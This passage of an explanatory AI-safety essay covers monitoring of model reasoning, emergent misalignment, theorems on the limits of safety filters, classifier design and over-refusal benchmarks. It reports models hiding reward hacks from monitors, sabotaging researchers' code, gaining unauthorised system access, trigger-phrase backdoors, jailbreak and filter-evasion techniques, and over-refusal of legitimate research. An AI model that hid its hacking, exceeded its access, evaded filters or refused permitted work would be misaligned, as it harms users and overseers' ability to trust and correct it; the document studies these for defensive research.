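*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

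During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone monitoring the run for those words would have seen what looked like a large improvement. But features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If we treat the 26% as a rise in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks, which a reader of the reasoning would miss, roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

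In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, although it comes from one small run and one comparison.

The result follows from how reinforcement learning works. A model that hacks and mentions it loses reward if the grader notices. It can avoid the loss by not hacking or by not mentioning the hack, and training makes either change more likely if it raises the score. The model can stop mentioning the hack without losing any reward, but if it stops hacking, it may fail the task. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

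The same thing can happen wherever a developer trains against the visible form of a behaviour, such as the word "refund" in the furniture shop's false promises.

A model's reasoning will not stay informative forever, even if developers leave it alone. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning contains when asked to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is exceptionally good at this, but that nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark for this skill did not exist yet.

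### When narrow training spreads

Kutasov and colleagues found that a change they wanted to spread often did not. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a narrow change spread much further than expected, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the models about other subjects. On eight questions the researchers had picked, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model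 for programming.

Training on secure code did no harm. Neither did training on insecure code when the user had asked for it for educational purposes, such as teaching a security class, so the flawed code alone did not cause the harm. The harm seems to depend on the kind of assistant that the examples imply. An assistant that quietly gives an unsuspecting user dangerous code is malicious, and the model may have learned to continue text as a malicious assistant would, whatever the subject.

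*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation, that the narrow training wears away the model's existing safety training. This resembles Kutasov and colleagues' account of blackmail, in which the model fell back on earlier habits where it had little safety training. Both explanations may be partly right.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers on other subjects only when the phrase was present. A tester who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

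Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research later observed a similar spread under more realistic conditions. They taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage the researchers' own project code when they set it to work on that code. After ordinary safety training with chat prompts, it behaved well in tests that resembled chats but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

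Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely stopped the spread, even though the model still cheated. This fits the result with the security class, since a model that cheats with permission is not behaving like a malicious assistant.

### Fewer gaps or different ones

There are two broad views of what training can do when a developer can't list every failure. One is that teaching a model principles will cover cases nobody wrote down, as it does with people. A new employee who understands why the shop must not mislead customers doesn't need a separate rule for each product. The other is that any training covers only some situations, and broader training just moves the gaps to situations nobody has checked.

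Emergent misalignment gives the first view some support. If training on 6,000 examples of bad code can make a model behave badly on many tasks unrelated to code, the model must have learned some connection between different kinds of bad behaviour. Training on good examples might work through the same connection, as it appears to have done with the advice data.

More evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. An agent worked on one failure at a time, and each attempt trained the target model for about half an hour on a single GPU. For all ten failures, the best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations run by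 an automated auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

This is evidence against the idea that targeted training always improves only the test result. The agents had to improve several benchmarks for the same failure at once, which probably made it harder to succeed with a trick that worked on only one. But all ten failures already had names and public tests, so the study shows that developers can often fix a failure once they can measure it well. That would have helped OpenAI with sycophancy only after someone had built a way to measure it.

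Events in the summer of 2026 give the second view its best support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In a fourth incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In all four, the testers had chosen to switch off the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

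Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in its reports on earlier models and had been using its broader training since Claude Opus 4.5, but the behaviour still appeared in a setting that the training had not covered well enough.

The claim that training only moves the gaps is too strong, however. If it were true, the model trained on advice should have done worse elsewhere on the audit, but its overall score improved. Broad training probably leaves fewer gaps than training on listed cases, though it does not provide a way to find those that remain, because an audit also checks only for behaviours that somebody chose to include.

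Developers can at least keep a test useful by not training the model on similar cases. After such training, a good score is little evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. Anthropic has kept blackmail dilemmas out of the training of later models, so that a bad result would still be a sign of a wider problem. But the company published the original scenario in 2025, and newer models may well have learned about it from the web.

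## What has been proved about the limits of filters

Training never brings the probability of "Sure" in the three-word example down to exactly zero. Since 2023, several groups have proved theorems that limit how far a developer can rely on such a probability being small enough to ignore, or on a filter catching whatever remains. The more closely a theorem's premises match a company's actual chatbot, the more the theorem matters to that company.

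### Behaviours that training leaves behind

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. The model's outputs have the same probabilities as if someone picked a component at random and used it for the whole text. Safety training makes α, the weight of the ill-behaved component, very small.

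A prompt changes these weights, because the model continues whatever text it receives. Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely to come from the ill-behaved component as from the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component after n sentences are about

10^n / 1,000,000.

The odds are even after six sentences and 100 to 1 after eight. If further training makes α a thousand times smaller, the prompt needs only three more sentences to reach the same odds.

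The theorem generalises this. Some prompt will bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved component's, and its length in sentences is at most about

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4),

where β measures how strongly each sentence separates the two components. Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat with a harmless trait, agreeableness. They estimated that about three sentences should be enough to reverse the trait, and this was close to what they observed. Nobody can extract the real components from a model, so they used a separately trained model as a stand-in for the ill-behaved one.

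Some defences force an attacker to write a longer prompt but don't make the attack impossible. A system prompt that asks for good behaviour increases the length needed roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's earlier refusals also increase it. Sampling 1,000 answers and showing the user only the best one would add just three sentences in the example above. Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the version without that training. They conjecture that such training makes a behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger.

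The theorem requires more than a small probability of bad behaviour. The ill-behaved component must behave badly after every possible prompt, and the two components must stay distinguishable however long the text gets. If a model slipped and said "Sure" 2% of the time regardless of the preceding text, it would have no such component, and no prompt could make the slip more likely. The success of many-shot jailbreaks suggests that real models often have something like such a component.

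The theorem also covers only a model without a filter. The prompts in the proof consist of text typical of the bad behaviour, and a separate filter might well recognise them.

### Undecidable programs and coded texts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can always correctly decide whether a computer program is permissible when the rule concerns what the program does.

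No filter can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete the user's files. This follows from Rice's theorem. If such a filter existed, we could take a program that searches for a number with some unusual property and add a line at the end that deletes the files. The new program would delete them only if the search finished, so we could use the filter to find out whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program.

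The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real computers. It also rules out only filters that make neither kind of error. A filter that let through only programs with no commands for changing files would have no false negatives, but it would block a great deal of useful software.

By the same reasoning, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always obey a given rule. Engineers can still design a particular program with properties they can prove, as Qin and colleagues did with their serving program.

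Glukhov and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a filter must block either everything or nothing, even when texts are limited in length. They assume that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user asks for, that the filter checks only the encoded answer, and that it must block any text the user could decode into a forbidden one.

For any forbidden sentence, there is a code that turns it into a harmless one, such as "The roses need watering". A filter cannot detect whether the user has that code, so it must block the harmless sentence too. The same applies to every other harmless sentence.

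A filter that also reads the request may find the code there, and the proof does not cover such a filter. However, if the request describes the code as a program, the filter has to work out what that program does, and Turing showed that this problem is unsolvable in general. The premise that models can apply any code was doubtful in 2023, when they made many mistakes with complicated instructions, but it is more realistic for a model that can write and run programs.

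Users can also collect harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them, as in the example of the stolen car. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. A filter that judges each answer separately can at best guarantee that every piece is permissible, and the pieces may still combine into something impermissible.

For this to be a threat, the user must know how the pieces fit together. Any model will output the letters of the alphabet, and every dangerous recipe is made of letters, but only someone who already has the recipe can put them in the right order. The danger comes mainly from people who have a plan but lack some of the parts. A provider can compare conversations from the same account, but a determined user can open several accounts. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a security problem and using measures such as access controls and user monitoring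 to reduce the risk, which nobody can eliminate.

### Harmful prompts that look innocent

Most safety classifiers are much smaller than the model they protect, because a large one would add cost and delay. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that any prompt filter can fail because of this difference in size.

Given any varied supply of innocent prompts, such as the everyday questions people send to a chatbot, Ball and colleagues show how to construct a model and a source of harmful prompts. The model follows the harmful prompts, yet no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones. The model responds to nearly all innocent prompts exactly as an ordinary model would. The result covers filters that must let nearly all innocent prompts through and have no access to the model's parameters,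 although their makers can send the model prompts to see what it does.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set amount of computing that many machines cannot share. In the original version,

solution = r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n.

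For example, if n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, someone who does not know the two primes has to start from 2 and square ten times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, divide the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and find 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the squaring can take hours, while the shortcut is still almost instant.

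Ball and colleagues then hide the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. They start with a program that generates innocent prompts, using random numbers to choose between words such as "big" and "large". They replace those numbers with a puzzle and a request encrypted so that only the puzzle's solution can decrypt it. Both look like random numbers to anyone who has not solved the puzzle, so the prompt looks like any other. The constructed model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in the time it has, so it cannot detect the request.

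Cryptographers believe that nobody can solve these puzzles quickly without knowing the primes, but they have not proved it. A quantum computer could break the original version, though newer ones may resist it. In a revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues also assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The 2025 version contains related theorems with different assumptions:

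| What the theorem covers | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Time-lock puzzles | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompt filter, where model and attacker share a secret key | One-way functions | All efficient ones |
| Prompt filter, where the model has a public key that attackers use | Public-key encryption | All efficient ones |
| Output filter, where harm is hard to judge | Time-lock puzzles | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model |

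"Efficient" here means roughly that the filter cannot break the encryption. The two theorems with keys apply to stronger filters, but only if someone has built the model to cooperate with attackers.

An output filter has an easier task because it can read the answer. In the proof, the answer contains a locked message that does harm only after someone takes the time to unlock it. The locked message represents harm that is hard to foresee, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a plainly written recipe for a nerve agent. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

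Ball and colleagues prove that a message hidden in a prompt's choice of words can survive a filter that rewords every prompt, if some method of marking text withstands the kind of edits the filter makes. No known method withstands all edits, so the theorem does not rule out that a filter could destroy the message by rewording heavily.

### How close the theorem is to deployed systems

Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived. They defend the theorem partly by pointing out that a regulator who imposes a filter without seeing inside the models needs one that works for every model, and a single counterexample is enough to rule that out. This argument is sound for a regulator but weaker for a developer, who can inspect its own model and fit a filter to it.

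They also argue that contrived weaknesses often become real. In 2016 thieves stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network through a flaw that had once looked purely theoretical. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports a similar case for language models, in which a team led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley exploited the gap in power between filter and model to get forbidden answers from several commercial systems. The time-lock work inspired the team's method, which itself needed no real cryptography.

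The magazine overstates the results, however, when it concludes that they should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. The theorem for prompt filters applies to a deployed system only if the filter is much weaker than the model and checks only the text, and the model finds and follows instructions that the filter doesn't have time to uncover. Developers can make these conditions less likely by letting the filter use the model's internal calculations, and can catch some of what the filter misses by also checking the model's answers.

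Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs at least as many resources as capability. Their proof shows that a filter much weaker than the model can fail, which is a good reason to worry about filters that use little compute, but it does not show that an equally powerful filter would succeed. They also ask why anyone would use an untrusted model if a trusted one of equal ability were available to check it. One answer is that two independent checks are safer than one. Hospitals have a second, equally well-trained pharmacist check a prescription because two people seldom make the same mistake.

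### Why avoiding every invalid output can cost breadth

Even with no attacker, a system that must never produce a bad output may have to give up good ones. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study a generator that learns only from examples of valid text. They want all its new output to be valid, and they want it to have breadth, meaning that it can produce every valid text it has not yet seen. A model that only outputs "I am a language model" always produces valid text but has almost no breadth.

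Suppose the possible texts are the whole numbers from 1 upwards, and either all of them are valid or exactly one is not. The generator must eventually allow every valid number and rule out any invalid one. A trainer shows it valid numbers, one at a time, but holds back 7. Because 7 may be the invalid number, the generator must eventually rule it out. Once it does, the trainer shows 7 and holds back 12 until the generator rules that out, and so on for ever. Every number eventually appears, so all of them are valid, yet the generator has wrongly ruled one out again and again. Therefore, no generator is guaranteed to reach a point after which it is always right.

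Validity alone is easy to achieve in this example, because the generator can always output the number after the largest one it has seen. Once the trainer has shown a number larger than the invalid one, this rule can never produce it. However, the rule allows only one output at a time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that valid generation without breadth is possible for any finite or infinite list of candidate languages.

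Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a generator cannot have both validity and breadth when the candidates are not "identifiable in the limit", meaning that no procedure can be sure of eventually settling on the right candidate from valid examples alone. Most interesting collections of languages are not identifiable in this sense. The proof covers all generators that produce text token by token, and later work extended the result to other kinds.

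The conflict disappears if the candidates are easier to tell apart. For example, if only one of the first ten numbers could be invalid, a generator designed for that case could rule out whichever number was still missing from the examples, and would eventually be right. The conflict also disappears if the trainer shows invalid examples, because the generator can then treat each number as valid until it is marked as invalid.

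Developers do give their models such negative examples, for instance when people rate answers as bad. Kalavasis and colleagues see their result as evidence that this feedback is valuable. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, after an unspecified number of examples, and a developer has to stop at some point. The generator's difficulty with 7 also arises for a filter whose harmless examples include no requests of a certain kind. Such requests may be missing because they are harmful, or because nobody has sent one yet.

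Full breadth is also a very strict standard, because a generator fails if it omits even one of infinitely many valid texts. Kalavasis and colleagues show that allowing a finite number of omissions does not help a generator that eventually stops changing. But they report that Kleinberg and Wei have since designed an algorithm that eventually produces only valid text and still covers a substantial share of the language. This suggests that a developer might have to give up only some breadth.

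A developer might also accept some invalid output in exchange for more breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that, for every combination of error rate and breadth, some collection of languages allows that combination but nothing stricter. Researchers do not yet know when a generator can gain breadth by making more errors.

An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which Kalavasis and colleagues summarise, puts a number on invented facts. It concerns models that are calibrated, which roughly means that statements they produce with a certain probability occur about that often in reality. Under some assumptions about the training data,

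rate of invented statements ≥ share of facts seen only once − miscalibration − 1/√n,

where n is the number of training examples. If a perfectly calibrated model learns from a million examples and 5% of the facts appear only once, at least 4.9% of its statements will be invented. A model can escape this limit by being miscalibrated, for example by favouring well-documented facts.

### What a model has learned

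Arvan (2025), a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues more broadly in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American) that no amount of testing can show which goal a model has learned. He concludes that aligning models is impossible.

Arvan compares the goal of telling humans the truth with the goal of telling the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lying after that. Any test before that date gives the same result for both. The date has now passed, but the argument works just as well with 2036. Since infinitely many goals fit any finite set of tests, he concludes that developers would probably discover a misaligned goal only after it had done harm.

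This is a version of the problem of induction, which philosophers have discussed since Hume. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman posed a similar problem with an invented colour, "grue". A thing is grue if it is first examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. If Arvan's argument showed that testing models is useless, it would show the same for testing bridges and medicines. It would also undermine his own remedy of controlling AI through police, military and social incentives, because we know only from past experience that these work.

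The argument shows that tests cannot provide certainty. But to show that misalignment is likely, Arvan would also need a reason to think that training produces strange goals about as often as simple ones, and counting the possible goals does not provide that reason. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, but scientists still make good predictions from simple curves. Language models often generalise in the simple way too. They follow instructions they have never seen, and can do so in other languages even when they were trained to follow instructions on English examples.

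Worrying about models is more justified than worrying about emeralds, because a model may be able to recognise a test and behave differently during it. The model that Betley and colleagues trained with a trigger phrase shows that a model's behaviour can depend on a hidden condition. A proof about infinitely many goals cannot establish how often ordinary training produces such conditions, so experiments are needed to find out.

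### Worst cases and ordinary misuse

People who build filters often object that these theorems are about worst cases or specially constructed models, and that a filter can be useful without being perfect. For most misuse this is right. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a chatbot how to poison a neighbour, and a filter stops all but the ten who are willing to spend a week looking for a way round it. That result is consistent with every theorem here, and the filter would be well worth having. Companies have used virus scanners for decades, even though Rice's theorem rules out a perfect one.

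The objection is less convincing when attackers deliberately search for the worst case. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can publish it, and others can then use it without skill or patience. The developer can update the filter much faster than it can retrain the model, but the prompt will work until then. How much this matters depends on the harm. A furniture shop can tolerate a false promise of a refund once a month, but even one success may be too many when the request is for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

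Unpredictability can hinder attackers too. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky consider attackers who can influence a model only through the examples in a prompt. They prove that it can be impossible even to approximate how many mistakes the model will make on restricted requests, so an attacker may be unable to break its safeguards predictably. This is somewhat reassuring about attacks that need many successes in a row, but much less so about an attacker who needs only one and can keep trying.

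A provider that wants near-certainty can use an allowlist for both requests and answers. Glukhov and colleagues describe such a system and observe that the model would then work like a large lookup table. The provider would also have to check that approved answers could not be combined into something forbidden.

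## How filters trade missed harm against blocked legitimate use

No filter can always tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and allowing only requests on an approved list would rule out most uses of a general-purpose model. Companies therefore use filters that make mistakes, but they have some control over which kind is more common. A stricter filter lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones.

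### How developers build a safety classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts with written rules listing what the filter should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes common medicines and school chemistry. Without the allowed list, the filter could easily learn to block chemistry in general. Anthropic calls these rules a constitution, but they are separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.

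A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category. Software translates and paraphrases these, and wraps some in known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The developers add harmless conversations collected from contractors, then train a language model on all these labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful.

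The system blocks a request or stops an answer as soon as its score passes a set threshold. The classifier for answers gives a new score after every token, so a long harmless answer has thousands of chances to be stopped by mistake.

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.45 to a question about why a pesticide was banned, 0.60 to a disguised request for a nerve agent and 0.98 to a plain request for one. A threshold of 0.9 stops only the plain request. A threshold of 0.5 stops both harmful requests, and 0.4 also stops the pesticide question. If the disguised request had scored 0.42, every threshold that stopped it would also have stopped the pesticide question, and only a better classifier could separate the two.

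Providers sometimes set the threshold low on purpose. They knowingly block some harmless requests as a safety margin, so that the filter also catches some harmful requests that the classifier has scored too low.

Sharma and colleagues chose their filter thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that stopped the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Testing could not determine what the limits should be, because that depends on how bad it is to miss an attack compared with blocking a student's legitimate request.

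### Why most blocks are mistakes

The most serious kinds of harmful request are rare, so even an accurate filter will block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 10 million requests are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 blocked requests is harmful.

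In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

share of blocks that are right = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f).

Reducing f to 0.05% helps a great deal, though most blocks are still mistakes:

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99 of 100 | 50,000 | 1 in 506 |
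| 0.05%, with a better classifier | 99 of 100 | 5,000 | 1 in 52 |
| 0.05%, with a higher threshold | 90 of 100 | 5,000 | 1 in 57 |

The last row assumes the developer keeps the old classifier and raises its threshold, so that ten harmful requests get through instead of one. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, about two-thirds of the requests blocked by the filter in the second row would be harmful.

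A filter may be worth having even if most of the requests it blocks are harmless. The filter in the first row blocks about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one. That is probably worthwhile if the harm is help with a nerve agent, but it isn't if the harm is a false promise about a sofa.

The average also hides how unevenly false positives can be spread across topics. Suppose 1% of all requests are about chemistry and every false positive falls on them. An overall rate of 0.05% then means that the filter blocks one chemistry request in 20. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's false positives rose more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

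### Anthropic's filters in 2025

The first filter that Sharma and colleagues tested was very strict. They invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked. They estimate that 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of the 113 reports submitted described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One method had seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the serving software let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

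This filter would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. An improved version for the same weapons, with a longer list of harmless categories and new thresholds, refused about 1.74%. A narrower filter for chemical weapons alone raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It stopped more than 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own training. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

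The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field and so could help an amateur through a long process. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bug bounty had found a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further tests of this generation of filters found four jailbreaks that got answers to every target question with at least half the detail. Finding one took 27 hours on average.

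### The 2026 successor

Some of the new attacks scattered a question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so a filter that read only the answer did not detect the harm. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about coded answers relies on the same weakness. But the disguises also made the model less useful to an attacker. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

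Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It worked better than the old pair of classifiers but used 50% more computation. They offset the increase by checking in two stages. A lightweight first check covers everything and passes anything suspicious to a better classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage wastes a little computing time instead of causing a refusal.

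In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. It takes numbers that the main model computes anyway, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up, which requires almost no extra computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe uses the main model's internal calculations, whereas Ball and colleagues assume in their theorem about weak filters that a filter cannot.

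This table compares the four designs, with the computing cost of the older filters set at 100:

| Filter | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

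The clearest gain is in cost. Anthropic puts the final version's extra computing at about 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4.

In the table, the final design refused about a third less often than the older design, but more often than the two intermediate designs. Anthropic's announcement describes a larger drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 study of a different filter.

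The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the older filters' rate, they would have expected 3.7, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance, even if the attempts were independent. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours, which is more reassuring. But experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

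### Measuring over-refusal

A refusal rate on all traffic reveals little about how filters affect the people most likely to be blocked, so researchers also build sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. These sets test for over-refusal, which is when a model declines a request it should have answered. *XSTest* (2023) was the first test set devoted to over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and found that models reacted too strongly to certain words. *OR-Bench* (2024) extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, the safer ones tended to over-refuse more.

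Newer studies differ on how general this pattern is. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.836) between how often models refuse harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Models refused its harmless questions about hate and discrimination most often, at 16.3% on average, and those about illegal activities only 3.3% of the time. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested 72 models on instructions for a care robot, found no significant correlation. Models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and some of the safest models refused no more of them than much less safe models did. Within a family of similarly safe models, though, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

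These results are consistent if a better model or classifier can reduce both kinds of error, while making an existing one stricter reduces one kind and increases the other. Anthropic's models show both patterns. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also reports that, in tests of coding for cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more.

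Biology shows the widest differences. Weidener and colleagues, whose protein-design prompts came up earlier, asked for the same kinds of work on ordinary human proteins and on proteins from dangerous organisms or toxins. They also wrote 15 plainly harmful requests. These are the percentages that some of the models refused in May 2026:

| Model | Ordinary proteins | Dangerous organisms or toxins | Plainly harmful |
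|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused ordinary work more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, but it could not refuse more plainly harmful requests because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. Grok 4.20 also refused every plainly harmful request, but refused very little ordinary work. Nobody in this study tried to disguise a request, so the results don't measure how much a safety margin helps against jailbreaks. Refusals in the middle column are also hard to judge, because those prompts describe legitimate research and refusing them may be a mistake.

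*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) did test disguised hazards. It gave agents 61 tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented ones that hid a danger in an attached file. One legitimate task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in work on antivenom. One dangerous task was to help produce an unnamed protein, and the agent could discover that it was a toxin only by examining its sequence.

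Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% for the dangerous ones. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often than the dangerous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model had examined the files. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model declined another 4%.

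The researchers had filled the legitimate tasks with alarming words and kept such words out of the dangerous ones. A filter would therefore do better on ordinary traffic than on these tasks, but the results still show that a careful attacker can avoid the words that get an honest biologist blocked. When the researchers asked agents to judge the tasks instead of doing them, some models recognised slightly more of the dangerous ones, but this result is preliminary because the filters blocked so many attempts.

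### When the text does not show the purpose

Some of these mistakes come from poor classification, and better rules can correct them. In 2026, Anthropic got Claude Fable 5's filter to divert about 85% fewer biology requests, mainly by describing harmless uses in more detail and retraining the classifier.

Other mistakes would remain even if a filter interpreted the text perfectly, because the text may not show what the person intends, as with the question about when a school lets the children out. *OR-Bench* gives the example of a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for, a question that a model should answer. If 10,000 people send that question and one is a thief, a filter that sees only the text must block all 10,000 or none, however large the classifier is.

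Dual-use requests like this, which serve both legitimate and harmful ends, are common in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from parts of a snake venom.

Users can state their purpose, but attackers can make the same statement. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the student's authorisation or role and 11.6% of the others. Removing these statements from the same prompts reduced refusals to 13.7%, so the statements themselves seem to have made the models more likely to refuse.

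That is frustrating for an honest student, but a model that believed every such claim would be easy to fool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports as a fault that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

### Partial answers

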